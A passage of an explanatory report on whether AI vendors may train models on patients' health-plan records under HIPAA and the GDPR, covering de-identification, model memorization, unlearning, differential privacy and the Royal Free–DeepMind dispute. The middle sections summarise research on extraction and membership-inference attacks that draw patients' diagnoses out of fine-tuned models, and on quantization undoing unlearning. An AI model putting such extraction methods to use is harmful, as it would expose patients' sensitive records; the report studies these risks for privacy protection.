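It is less certain that the vendor may train a single model for the same twelve plans on their combined records. The argument for allowing it is that training a model is a kind of data analysis, and each plan would use the result in its own operations. But Morgan Lewis warns in a June 2026 article that permission to aggregate data may not extend to broader AI development, and that using a common vendor does not by itself authorise broad secondary use. Providing the model to a thirteenth customer would be especially hard to justify,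 since that customer contributed no records to the original analysis. If every new customer joined the pool when it signed, as the vendor might argue, a limited exception would become permission for almost any shared product. Nothing in HHS's explanation suggests that the department intended this.

### Research and permission from patients

The Privacy Rule defines research as a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine says commercial AI development can arguably qualify if it is systematic and its results are meant to apply beyond the people studied. It notes that HHS treats drug companies' commercial studies as research, and that federal guidance does not make publication the deciding factor. As under the GDPR, the argument is stronger for an experiment than for routine retraining, which may improve the product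 without producing a general finding.

Davis Wright Tremaine emphasises that calling the work research is not enough by itself. The vendor generally needs each patient's permission or a waiver from an institutional review board or privacy board, a committee that reviews research. A privacy board must include someone with no ties to the covered entity or the research sponsor. To grant a waiver, either board must find that the privacy risk is minimal and that the researchers could not practicably do the work without the waiver or without protected health information. The last condition may be hard to meet, because Jeong and colleagues studied clinicians' corrections using 30,000 de-identified visits, and a board could reasonably ask why a vendor needs identifiable ones.

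The business associate agreement must also permit research, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that these agreements typically do not. The quality improvement entry in the definition of health care operations excludes studies whose primary purpose is generalizable knowledge. A vendor that tells the review board that its project seeks such knowledge will therefore find it harder to persuade Medicare that it is ordinary quality improvement.

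The remaining option is to ask Dana to sign an *authorization*. This form must describe the information, identify who will disclose and receive it, state each purpose, and give an expiry date or event. Dana can revoke it in writing, except to the extent that someone has already relied on it. If Dana revokes it after the vendor has trained a model, that may be too late to affect that model, but it should keep the file out of the next one.

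With narrow exceptions, a plan may not make treatment, payment or benefits depend on a signed authorization. On paper, Dana therefore has a freer choice than a claimant who must consent to receive money. A vendor also can't include the permission in the prior authorization request, because the Privacy Rule generally forbids combining an authorization with another document. Collecting thousands of separate signatures would be slow, and the patients who agreed might differ from those who refused, which would make the training data less representative.

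### The dispute over shared products

Lawyers can defend training a shared product as part of the service to the plan or as part of the vendor's own administration.

On the service view, Medicare bought a product that improves with use. Because Medicare receives every new version, the training serves its operations, and any benefit to other customers is incidental. The lawyer Kim Stanger leaves some room for this argument in a separate Holland & Hart note on business associates. Stanger writes that it is risky for a business associate to use health information for its own product development unless that development is within the scope of the services specified in the agreement.

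The wording of the regulations partly supports this view. The definition of a business associate, as printed by govinfo (2018), refers to work "on behalf of such covered entity" but does not require that the work benefit only that entity. That leaves room for repairs that start from Dana's log and reach every customer.

Even if the agreement lists product development as a service, it cannot authorise something that Medicare could not do itself, and Medicare could not use Dana's file simply to improve a private insurer's software. Holland & Hart's 2020 analysis describes product development as risky unless it falls within both the agreed services and "a use permitted by the covered entity". One practical test is whether Medicare would want the same training on the same records if it were the vendor's only customer. Training to correct a misreading of Medicare's coverage policy would pass,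 but training to add a feature for a market that Medicare has no part in would not.

Training that passes this test may still produce a model that the vendor can sell. Giving the model to another customer uses or discloses protected health information only if some of that information remains in the model. If none remains, HIPAA does little to restrict the later sale, even though the vendor could not legally have trained the model for that sale. The vendor's purpose at the time of training therefore matters a great deal, but outsiders can rarely verify it.

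Alternatively, a vendor can concede that product improvement is its own purpose and rely on the exception for the "proper management and administration of the business associate", which HHS has never defined. Stanger sets out the argument for a broad reading. A covered entity's health care operations include its "business management and general administrative activities", which include customer service and data analyses for customers. The vendor's exception uses similar words, so it arguably covers similar internal work.

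The comparison with health care operations gives vendors limited help, because that list has a separate entry for "business planning and development" and the vendor's exception echoes only the entry on management and administration. If HHS chose the words deliberately, it left development out of the exception. The exception also applies only "if necessary", and a company can keep its accounts, answer complaints and obey the law without training a model on a patient's file. HHS says in its guidance that covered entities may not share information for a business associate's "independent use or purposes", except as needed for the business associate's proper management and administration.

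HHS's 2000 response to a comment on data mining supports the narrow reading less than Stanger suggests. Stanger cites it as confirmation that the exception does not cover mining for the vendor's own purposes, but HHS wrote that mining for a purpose *not specified in the contract* violates the contract. It did not say whether a contract could permit some mining as management. Still, Stanger found no HHS commentary that allows product development under this exception, and the rule's wording also supports the narrow reading.

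The narrow reading is therefore better. A vendor has a reasonable case for improving a shared product when the training serves Medicare's own operations, and a possible case when all the plans whose records it combines have agreed to aggregation, but it has no general right to improve whatever it sells. Neither argument works for a different product, such as the prediction tool for private insurers, so the vendor would need authorizations, an approved research project or properly de-identified data.

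### HHS has not ruled on AI training

As of early December 2026, HHS has published no guidance, regulation or penalty that decides whether a business associate may train AI models on protected health information. Its recent work on AI and on HIPAA has dealt with other questions.

Morgan Lewis' *Key Takeaways from the 43rd National HIPAA Summit* (2026) reports that Paula Stannard, who directs HHS's Office for Civil Rights, said at a conference in April 2026 that HIPAA's Security Rule applies to AI as it does to any other technology. The rule covers safeguards for electronic information. The office identified risks such as data leaks, poisoned data, and exposure of patients' information to companies without a business associate agreement. A vendor could avoid all of these risks and still train on records for a purpose the law doesn't permit.

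HHS proposed changes to the Security Rule in January 2025. Paubox's *Where to get reliable information on AI and HIPAA* explains that the proposal would cover electronic health information in training data, prediction models and algorithms, and would require organisations to list the AI software that handles such information. More than 100 hospital and provider groups want HHS to withdraw the proposal, which the department expected to cost about $9 billion in the first year. It was still not final in mid-2026. If adopted, it would require training data to be secured but would not give vendors permission to collect them. The inventory would make it harder for a vendor to train a model without the health plan knowing.

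In December 2025 HHS asked for ideas for speeding up the use of AI in care and received more than 7,000 comments. The HIPAA Journal's *HHS Provides Update on its Artificial Intelligence RFI* reports that the industry wanted help with governance and with recognising good tools. The steps HHS described in reply include AI agents for heart disease and a competition for tools that help carers, but none of them clarifies vendors' rights to data.

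The department finished revising the Privacy Rule in November 2026, nearly six years after proposing the changes (Alder, 2026, *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*). The main changes listed in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) concern patients' access to their records, transfers to health apps and the coordination of care, not AI training. The revision takes effect in January 2027, and most organisations have until July to comply. They have longer to amend qualifying business associate agreements, so many plans will be rereading these contracts anyway and could add a clause on training.

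### Silence, sale and the end of the contract

The contract must permit each use of protected information, so a vendor may not make a use that the agreement does not mention. This applies even to data aggregation and the vendor's own administration. It also applies to de-identification, which is itself a use of protected information. Announcing a new AI feature by email does not give a vendor the right to train it on patients' files. The HIPAA Journal's *When AI Technology and HIPAA Collide* describes such announcements from vendors as all too common.

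Few vendors will rely on an agreement's complete silence, however. An agreement may allow uses "to provide the services" but define the services in another document, which might include improving the vendor's products. Morgan Lewis reports that agreements with AI vendors often permit de-identification and data aggregation, and advises health organisations to watch for these permissions. At the April conference, its lawyers and their fellow panelists suggested that agreements should restrict training on protected health information and define permitted uses in more detail. Subcontractors must accept the same restrictions as the vendor, including any company that supplies the underlying language model and receives Dana's file.

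The Privacy Rule also forbids selling protected health information without the patient's authorization. A sale is a disclosure for which the covered entity or business associate receives payment, directly or indirectly, from the recipient or on the recipient's behalf. The ban covers a vendor that sells Dana's file to an insurer. If a vendor instead trains a model internally and sells only the model, the ban does not apply as long as the model contains no protected information, because the vendor has not disclosed the file.

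A discount is harder to classify. Suppose the vendor offers Medicare 10% off in return for training rights. The discount looks like an indirect payment for disclosing the records, and the exception for business associates covers only arrangements in which the covered entity pays the vendor for work on its behalf. But HHS explained in 2013 that a sale occurs when the covered entity "primarily is being compensated to supply data", so the vendor could argue that Medicare is mainly buying a review service. A separate price for training rights would weaken that argument, which gives both sides a reason to hide the value of the data in the overall fee.

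When the contract ends, the vendor must, if feasible, return or destroy all protected health information that it still holds "in any form" and keep no copies. This includes information the vendor created for the plan as well as what it received. The vendor must therefore return or destroy the software's recommendation, the nurse's correction and a test set built from finished cases, along with the surgeon's notes. It can keep the threshold of 0.80, which contains no information about Dana.

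If the vendor can't feasibly return or destroy the information, the agreement's protections continue, and the vendor may use the information only for the purposes that make return or destruction infeasible. If a trained model contains protected information, arguing that nobody can extract a single file from it does not free the vendor to keep selling the model. The vendor would have to explain why further sales are among the purposes that prevent deletion, which seems difficult.

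### Who can enforce the rules

The Office for Civil Rights can investigate and fine both the plan and the vendor. State attorneys general can sue on behalf of their residents. Federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges against anyone who knowingly obtains or discloses identifiable health information in violation of HIPAA. The maximum sentence is ten years if the person intended to use the information for commercial advantage.

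Patients have no direct right to sue under HIPAA. The federal appeals court in New Orleans held this in *Acara v. Banks* (2006), and other courts have agreed. Dana can complain to HHS or try a claim under state law, such as negligence or breach of confidence. In 2014, Connecticut's highest court accepted that HIPAA's requirements could help show how carefully a provider should have acted. But state law varies, and it is hard for patients to bring a claim when they have no way of knowing that a company trained a model on their files.

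The plan is better placed to find out. Its contract must require the vendor to report any use it learns of that the contract does not allow, and must let the plan end the contract for a serious violation. A plan that knows of a pattern of violations must take reasonable steps to stop it. But the mandatory terms give HHS, not the plan, access to the vendor's internal records on how it uses the information. A plan that wants to inspect the training logs must negotiate that right, which is why the panelists at the April conference suggested adding audit rights.

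Enforcement may be especially awkward for Medicare, because HHS both runs the programme and houses the Office for Civil Rights. An investigation of Medicare's vendor could reveal that another part of the department wrote a careless agreement. The office also has other stated priorities, which Morgan Lewis lists as patients' access to their records, failures to assess and manage security risks, and the confidentiality of addiction treatment records. Unless a plan audits its vendor or an employee reports the practice, people outside the company may never learn of the training.

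## De-identified data and what stays in a trained model

A vendor can avoid most of HIPAA's restrictions by *de-identifying* the records, which means removing or altering details until the law no longer treats the data as being about identifiable people. HHS's *May a HIO de-identify information*, guidance for organisations that exchange medical records, confirms that a business associate may then use the data "for any purpose", subject to other laws. The vendor could train its prediction tool for private insurers on a de-identified copy of Dana's file.

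The vendor may make a de-identified copy only if the business associate agreement permits it, because de-identifying a file is itself a use of it. A short clause that lets the vendor "de-identify data" without stating a purpose can therefore undo the agreement's detailed limits on product development.

The vendor can also move the de-identified copy elsewhere. According to HHS's *If a CSP receives and maintains only information that has been de-identified*, a cloud company that holds only de-identified data is not a business associate, and the Security Rule does not require it to protect that data. When the contract ends, HIPAA does not require the vendor to return or destroy the de-identified copy, because it is no longer protected health information.

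### HIPAA's two methods

Under the Safe Harbor method, the vendor removes 18 kinds of identifier of the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household members. They include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, medical record numbers, fingerprints and full-face photographs. The vendor must delete places smaller than a state, although it may keep the first three digits of a postcode if more than 20,000 people live in the area they cover. It may keep the year of a date but not the day or month, and it must group all ages over 89 together. The last kind covers any other unique number, characteristic or code.

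The rules on dates and places guard against *linkage*, in which someone matches the remaining details to a list that includes names, such as a voter roll. HHS cites estimates that date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code single out more than half of American residents, while year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out about 0.04%.

Safe Harbor also requires that the organisation have no *actual knowledge* that the remaining information could identify someone. HHS reads this narrowly, so an organisation does not have actual knowledge merely because it has read studies about re-identifying similar data.

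The other method is *Expert Determination*. Someone with suitable statistical experience must find and document that the risk of an expected recipient identifying anyone is "very small". HHS requires no particular qualification and sets no numerical limit on the risk. The expert might keep exact dates, which Safe Harbor forbids, and compensate by grouping ages into bands or deleting unusual cases. One common measure is *k-anonymity*, which requires each record to share its identifying details with at least k − 1 others. HHS does not prescribe a value for k.

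Expert Determination suits a vendor that needs detailed records, but the finding depends heavily on the expert's assumptions. The rule does not stop the vendor from choosing and paying the expert, and it does not require the finding to have an expiry date. Morgan Lewis advises organisations to reassess the risk of re-identification periodically, since outside data and analytic techniques change. The firm also warns that replacing names with codes is not enough by itself, because anyone with the key can reverse it, and that synthetic data may still expose real people.

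HHS accepts that both methods leave some risk that people could be identified. The methods also keep most of the data a developer wants, because the list of identifiers does not include the system's recommendation, the nurse's correction or the result of the appeal. A de-identified decision record can therefore be nearly as useful for training as the original.

### Why free text is hard to clean

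In a database, a program can simply delete the column of names. Clinical notes and appeal letters have no such columns. Suppose Dana's file contains this invented note, in which "pt" means patient and "PT" means physiotherapy:

> 52yo, low back pain since the roof fell in at Harlan Cold Storage. Sister Hope drives pt to PT. Pain was 5/10 last visit, 8/10 on 3/14. Pt has little hope of going back to work but still coaches the county's only girls' wrestling team. Dr Marsh advises stimulator.

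Safe Harbor requires the vendor to remove the employer's name, the sister's name and the date. The software has to distinguish the name "Hope" from the word "hope", and the date 3/14 from the pain score 5/10. The vendor may keep Dr Marsh's name, because Safe Harbor does not cover the names of care providers.

Even if the software gets all of this right, anyone in the county can work out who coaches the wrestling team. That detail probably falls under the catch-all for unique characteristics, but a program that looks for names and numbers will not find it. The roof collapse is harder to classify. HHS says an organisation must act if it knows that news coverage would identify the patient, but a vendor cleaning a million notes is unlikely to know what the local paper reported.

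Software accuracy also varies from one institution to another. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (2026) cites a test in which a neural network trained on one collection of notes found only 39% of the names in another hospital's nursing notes, while older dictionary-based tools found 97%. A vendor that tests its software on hospital notes therefore knows little about how it will handle physiotherapists' receipts and handwritten appeals.

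High scores can also be misleading. *Morpheus* (2026), an evaluation of software for Greek medical text, discusses a language model that removed 99.2% of the identifying characters from 250 German clinical letters. The German test counted only the patient's name, birth date, number and address. In the Greek evaluation, 254 of the 271 missed identifiers were dates of care or details of institutions, which the German test did not count. The human annotators who supply the answers for such tests also make mistakes. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026) reports identifiers that both the software and the annotators had missed.

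Even software that catches 99% of identifiers would miss 10,000 of them in 100,000 files that contain ten each. Language models can catch more of the unusual ones, but *Not What the Doctor Ordered* (2025), a review of such systems, warns that they sometimes also change clinical facts. If the software changed six weeks of physiotherapy to two, the next model would learn from the cleaned record that Dana's appeal should have failed.

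*Paradox of De-identification* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes the more basic criticism that the government designed Safe Harbor for tables of categories, whereas clinical notes describe a person's life. According to Straight Arrow News' *HIPAA promised to keep your medical data secret*, the team found that AI can restore identifying details removed from patients' records. This weakens the assumption that deleting a fixed list of details is enough. Not every cleaned note is identifiable in practice, though, because an attacker still needs outside information to link it to a name.

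### Coded records in Europe

European law is stricter. Data are *anonymous*, and therefore outside the GDPR, only if nobody can identify the person by means they are reasonably likely to use. Vendors more often hold pseudonymised (coded) records, while the agency keeps the key. Until recently, it was unclear whether such records are personal data for a company without the key.

The EU's highest court addressed this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board, which deals with failing banks, transferred Banco Popular's shares to a buyer in 2017 and later asked the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they deserved compensation. It gave each comment a random code and sent 1,104 comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Only the board could connect the codes to names. The transfer to Deloitte led to five complaints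 because the board's privacy notice had not mentioned the firm.

The court rejected the Supervisor's argument that coded data are always personal data for everyone. Such data may not be personal data for a recipient like Deloitte, but only if the recipient cannot undo the coding or identify people another way, such as by cross-checking against other information. The judges did not decide whether Deloitte met those conditions and sent the case back to the lower court.

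The court ruled against the board on the privacy notice. According to the court's press release, the duty to tell people who will receive their data applies when an organisation collects the data, and depends on whether that organisation can identify them. The comments were clearly personal data for the board, so it had to name Deloitte as a recipient whether or not Deloitte could identify the people who wrote them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, but the court interprets its matching provisions in the same way as the GDPR's.

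The ruling does little to help a vendor that runs the agency's system, because the vendor handles Dana's named file every day and could match a coded copy to it in seconds. Moving the copy to a separate training team probably makes no difference, since the same company still has the means to identify Dana.

A separate company that receives only coded records has a better argument, particularly if the records contain scores and outcomes but no doctors' letters. Even then, the data would still be personal from the agency's point of view, so the agency would need a compatible purpose for sharing them and would have to tell claimants about the recipient. The court added that coded data become personal again if they pass to someone who can identify the people in them. A private insurer, for example, might well be able to identify Dana using its own records of Dana's treatment.

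### How a model can reveal its training data

Training is supposed to teach a model general patterns, such as which treatments usually follow a back injury. Sometimes the model also becomes able to reproduce particular passages from its training data, which researchers call *memorization*. This happens because training raises the probability of the exact words in each example, and these increases accumulate when a passage appears many times. Health records are especially prone to this because clinicians often copy old notes into new ones.

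In an *extraction* attack, someone gets the model to produce memorized text, usually by supplying the beginning of a document or some facts about a person. In 2021, Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages from GPT-2, an early language model, including some with names and telephone numbers. Early results for medical models were more reassuring. The same year, Lehman and colleagues tried to recover patients' names and conditions from an older type of model trained on hospital notes, and had little success.

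*Membership inference* asks a narrower question. The attacker already has a record, x, and wants to know whether the developer trained on it. One method is to calculate the model's average surprise at the text:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here n is the number of words or word fragments, and p is the probability the model assigns to each one given those before it. If L(x) is much lower than for a comparable model that was not trained on the record, the record was probably in the training data. This can be sensitive even if the attacker learns nothing else. If a vendor trained only on appeals over nerve stimulators, the presence of Dana's record in the training data would show that Dana had asked for one and been refused.

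Membership inference attacks have been weak against large general-purpose models. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many comparison models for *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and their attacks worked better than guessing but not reliably. A vendor that fine-tunes repeatedly on a few thousand decision records makes these attacks easier, because each record has more influence on the resulting model.

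### Experiments on patient records

The most detailed evidence about medical language models comes from *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2026). The researchers further trained Qwen3.5-9B, a model whose weights anyone can download, on 378,035 notes about 26,948 patients of American family doctors. The notes still contained names, and the model was trained on the full set three times.

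The team then simulated attackers who knew different things about a patient. They asked the model to write a note for that patient and checked whether it revealed any of six sensitive diagnoses, including HIV, depression and a past abortion. To separate memorization from good guessing, they ran the same test on similar patients whose notes were not in the model's training data.

They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

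| What the attacker knows | Average AUROC | Advantage over patients outside the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, marital status, job, number of children | 0.528 | 0.000 |
| The same, plus name | 0.568 | 0.020 |
| The same, plus name and some medicines | 0.593 | 0.024 |
| Name, birth date, last visit, doctor and practice | 0.739 | 0.223 |

An appointment reminder and a birth date are enough for the attack in the last row, so billing staff, relatives and anyone who sees the patient's email could try it. With that information, the AUROC was 0.91 for abortion and 0.82 for HIV, and almost 96% of the generated notes contained a run of at least 30 words or word fragments copied from the patient's real notes. On average, these generated notes copied from nearly three different visits.

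Ronaghi and colleagues also found that about 36% of the copied text was standard wording, such as lists of normal findings, which reveals little about anyone. When the model disclosed that a patient had had an abortion, it was right 98% of the time, but the researchers had chosen a test group in which half the patients had had one. In the training data the share was about 8%, and at that rate the same error rates would make such disclosures right roughly 80% of the time. The researchers had also selected patients with sensitive diagnoses for training, and they tested the model before the further training that developers use to turn it into a chatbot. The experiment therefore shows that serious leakage can happen, but doesn't measure how often it happens in products.

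In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) tested something closer to what a vendor would do with decision records. They fine-tuned models on 10,000 inpatient records from Yale's hospital system to diagnose patients. This raised one model's accuracy from 48.6% to 54.8%. When given the opening of each training record, the same model reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information across 10,000 answers. Most were dates or ages, but 901 were names, a category that includes doctors who signed reports.

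The team also read 200 of the answers that overlapped most clearly with the original records. They found 30 identifiers that the detection software had missed, and 98 other sensitive details, such as histories of alcohol abuse and family deaths. Cleaning the records with the same software before training would have left those details in.

Stopping training early may not solve the problem. In another of their models, memorization rose sharply by the third or fourth pass through the data, but accuracy kept improving until the seventh. Later training does not reliably erase what a model has memorized either. Li and colleagues compared a medical model before and after fine-tuning on exam questions and found that up to 87% of the memorized passages were the same. Those passages came from clinical guidelines, not patients' files, but the result gives a vendor little reason to assume that its next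 update will remove Dana's record.

The results are milder for a model trained on de-identified data. In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) studied a model that takes sequences of medical codes for diagnoses, drugs and tests as input, with no free text. When they gave it only a patient's age and other demographic details, it did not reveal sensitive diagnoses. Its AUROC for infectious diseases rose from 0.548 to 0.742 when they gave it the first 50 codes from a record.

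Much of that improvement may come from legitimate inference. In one case the model predicted HIV from a very low count of a type of immune cell, as a doctor might. In another, the prompt included little about a 48-year-old patient except a history of falls, and the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of its attempts. Tonekaboni and colleagues flagged that case for further tests because nothing in the prompt clearly suggested alcohol abuse.

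The case of a vendor that de-identifies decision records and then fine-tunes a language model on them lies between the cases these experiments tested. Removing names should make it much harder to ask the model about Dana and to recognize Dana in its answers. Missed identifiers and unusual life details would remain in the records, and the Yale results suggest that a model can memorize both. Ronaghi and colleagues propose testing de-identified notes next.

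### When a model counts as personal data

Which rules apply when a vendor sells a model depends on whether the model contains personal data. According to the EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), a model trained on personal data is not automatically personal data, but its developer cannot assume it is anonymous just because its weights are numbers.

The EDPB's test has two parts, and a model must meet both for every person in its training data. The likelihood that someone could extract personal data about that person directly from the model must be insignificant, and so must the likelihood that a user could obtain it through queries, intentionally or not. A regulator has to consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, including people who were never supposed to have access to the model. The developer must supply evidence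 of, for example, how it selected and cleaned the data and how the model withstood attacks.

Ronaghi and colleagues' model would fail, since looking at an appointment reminder is an easy attack. A model trained on short, coded records might pass, and the decision threshold of 0.80 certainly would.

If a model fails the anonymity test, the vendor is processing personal data each time it runs or sells the model. Its customers also need to make an appropriate check that the developer did not train the model unlawfully. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the EDPB considers that unlawful training should not affect its later use. Regulators can still penalise the unlawful training itself, and the EDPB's opinion allows them to order the deletion of a model when lesser measures would not work.

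HHS has not published a comparable test, so it is unclear how much leakage would restrict the sale of a model under HIPAA.

### Deleting the data and deleting the model

Suppose Medicare ends its contract and the vendor deletes every copy of Dana's file. The model does not change, because its weights contain no separate copy of the file that the vendor could find and erase.

The sure way to remove the file's influence is to go back to a version of the model from before it was trained on the file and repeat the training without it. That is affordable for a small fine-tuned model but not for a leading general-purpose one. A vendor can avoid much of the difficulty by using low-rank adaptation to keep the results of training on Medicare's records in a separate add-on. Deleting the add-on leaves the original model as it was before that training.

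American regulators have sometimes required companies to delete the models too. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, first did this in 2019, when it ordered Cambridge Analytica to destroy algorithms derived from Facebook users' data. In 2021 it settled with Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology, which it then sold to other businesses. The company had to delete the photos of people who had closed their accounts, and any facial recognition models it had developed with users' photos.

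Everalbum's conduct resembles the fourth use of operational data, building a different product. The FTC treated the models as the proceeds of deception, so it did not have to resolve the technical dispute about memorization or prove that the models could reproduce anybody's photo. It later imposed similar terms on the company behind WeightWatchers, over data about children, and on the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, over facial recognition in its shops.

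An agency should not rely on this remedy. The FTC has to discover the training and show that it was unfair or deceptive, which is easier if the vendor promised not to do it than if the contract was vague. Most of the orders are settlements, so courts have hardly tested them. The orders also concerned fairly specialised models, and it is uncertain whether the FTC would make a company destroy a general-purpose model because it was trained on a few thousand improper files. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House also told the FTC to review its past orders and seek to change any that unduly burden AI innovation.

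### The limits of machine unlearning

*Machine unlearning* is an attempt to remove the effect of particular records from a trained model without repeating all the training. Ideally, the vendor would end up with the model it would have had if it had never used those records.

A developer that plans ahead can get close to this, for example by training twenty small models on separate batches of cases and combining their answers by vote. Deleting Dana's file would then mean retraining only the model trained on it. But each small model learns from fewer examples, and few developers build large language models this way.

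Most methods for language models instead train the finished model to give the unwanted text a low probability while trying to preserve its other abilities. The model may stop producing the text but still contain the information. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that methods designed to preserve a model's usefulness left an average of about 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge in place. Rounding the weights to fewer digits, a routine step that makes models cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. A vendor could therefore pass a deletion test and then restore the information by rounding the weights for release.

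An agency would also struggle to check a vendor's claim that it has removed a record's influence from a model. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that training with or without a record can lead to the same weights. Inspecting the finished model therefore cannot prove that unlearning took place, so the agency would need trustworthy records of how the vendor did it.

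### What differential privacy guarantees and costs

*Differential privacy* limits what a model can learn from any one record in the first place. Let D and D′ be two sets of training data that are identical except that one includes Dana's record. A training method M is differentially private if, for every set S of models it might produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The number ε (epsilon) limits how much Dana's record can change the probability of any result, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for failure. In practice, the developer caps the effect of each example on the weights and adds random noise at every step.

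The guarantee covers every attack, including those not yet invented. Suppose an attacker thinks there is a 50% chance that Dana's record was in the training data. If ε is 1 and we ignore δ, studying the model can raise that estimate to 73% at most. If ε is 8, the estimate can rise to 99.97%, so a vendor that advertises differential privacy without stating ε has promised very little.

The agency must also ask what counts as one record. In Ronaghi and colleagues' data, patients had about 14 notes each. If a vendor protects each note with an ε of 1, the guarantee for a patient with 14 notes weakens to an ε of 14, which is practically worthless. The vendor would have to set the limit per patient rather than per note, which requires more noise.

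Differential privacy adds noise during training, which makes models less accurate and training more expensive. In September 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a billion-parameter language model trained from scratch with differential privacy. Google detected no memorization, but found that the model performed about as well as ordinary models from about five years earlier. Performance usually drops less when a developer uses differential privacy only for fine-tuning, because the model already has its general abilities.

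The method most limits what the model can learn from unusual cases. If only three patients in the records won an appeal with a physiotherapist's receipts, the method is designed to keep the model from learning much from any of them, even though a reviewer might consider those three cases the most instructive.

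## Past disputes over the reuse of health data

Patients seldom learn from a hospital that a technology developer has their records, and are more likely to find out from a newspaper or press release, sometimes years later. This happened in five cases in Britain, the United States and Australia between 2015 and 2025, and each became a public dispute. In most cases, people feared that the records were being reused more widely than anyone ever proved.

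### The Royal Free and DeepMind

In September 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which ran three hospitals, agreed to share patient records with Google's AI company DeepMind. The next month it sent DeepMind up to four years of past records and opened a live feed of new ones. The records covered about 1.6 million patients, according to the High Court's judgment in *Andrew Prismall v Google UK Limited & Anor* (2023). They could include names and addresses, admissions, blood test and X-ray results, codes for earlier diagnoses and sometimes clinicians' notes. The trust did not tell the patients, ask for their consent or let them opt out.

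The trust wanted an app, which became Streams, to warn clinicians of acute kidney injury (sudden kidney failure). But the agreement with Google also provided for "diagnosis and decision support" across a range of illnesses and organs. In October 2015 Google and DeepMind asked an NHS ethics committee to approve a study using machine learning to predict kidney injury, and the committee did so. A five-year memorandum signed in January 2016 set out DeepMind's wish to make the trust "a key development site for future projects".

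According to Google's evidence, DeepMind did much less with the records than these documents allowed. Its engineers designed Streams using invented patients. The app contained no AI, and applied a standard NHS decision tree to each patient's level of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Between December 2015 and December 2016, clinicians tested the app on real records by comparing their own diagnoses with its alerts. Cían Hughes, a doctor who helped to develop Streams, estimated that these tests involved 200 to 300 patients, although the app's database also held everyone else's records. Google said that the machine learning project never went ahead. The patients' lawyers could not contradict this, but no trial has tested it. It is therefore proven that DeepMind used the records to test a new product, but only suspected that it used them to train an AI model.

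The trust defended the transfer as *direct care*, arguing that testing Streams was part of treatment. Patients are assumed to agree that the people treating them may share their records for direct care. The National Data Guardian, who advises the NHS on confidentiality, rejected this argument in a letter to the trust, *Sharing of information by the Royal Free with Google DeepMind* (2016). In her view, developing a technology is not direct care, even if the finished product will provide it.

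Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reached the same conclusion in July 2017. It announced in *Royal Free* (2017) that the trust had broken the Data Protection Act 1998, partly because patients did not know about the tests and would not have expected them. Inside Privacy's *UK Hospital DeepMind Trial Failed to Comply with UK Data Protection Law* gives the regulator's example of a patient who had visited the emergency department in the previous five years and would not have expected another organisation to use data from that visit to test a mobile app.

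In *Four lessons NHS Trusts can learn from the Royal Free case*, the ICO also said it was not persuaded that the trust needed to disclose 1.6 million records to test Streams, and that the trust had assessed the privacy risks only after DeepMind had the data. Google later argued that the ICO had misunderstood the tests, since clinicians looked at only a few hundred patients' records. That argument may help Google, but it makes the trust's decision to share so many records harder to defend. Streams would need past test results once it was in daily use, but daily use did not start until February 2017, 16 months after the transfer.

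The ICO could have fined the trust up to £500,000. Instead it asked the trust to sign an undertaking to find a proper legal basis for the project, assess its effect on privacy and commission an audit. Only the trust gave an undertaking, because it was the controller of the data. Suleyman and King (2017) responded on DeepMind's website in *The Information Commissioner, the Royal Free, and what we've learned*. They emphasised that DeepMind had been a processor acting on the trust's instructions, but conceded that the first contract should have been much more detailed and that DeepMind should have publicised the work from the start.

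The law firm A&O Shearman called DeepMind's involvement "in many ways, a red herring". Its *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* argues that the trust would have broken most of the same rules if it had built and tested the app itself. This is right about direct care and informing patients. It is less convincing about the contract, because a hospital that tests its own software doesn't have to control what another company may do with the records. The ICO found the contract too loose to keep the data to a minimum and limit the purpose of the processing.

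The argument about direct care continued after the ruling. The trust commissioned an audit from the law firm Linklaters, which concluded in May 2018 that testing Streams had not breached patients' confidence. The National Data Guardian wrote to the ICO to disagree.

### The failed claim for 1.6 million patients

Andrew Prismall, who had received extensive treatment at the Royal Free Hospital, sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all the patients. He dropped his first claim, under data protection law, after the Supreme Court decided in *Lloyd v Google* (2021) that losing control of one's data was not enough for compensation under the Data Protection Act 1998. In 2022 he brought a second claim for misuse of private information, a separate wrong in English law.

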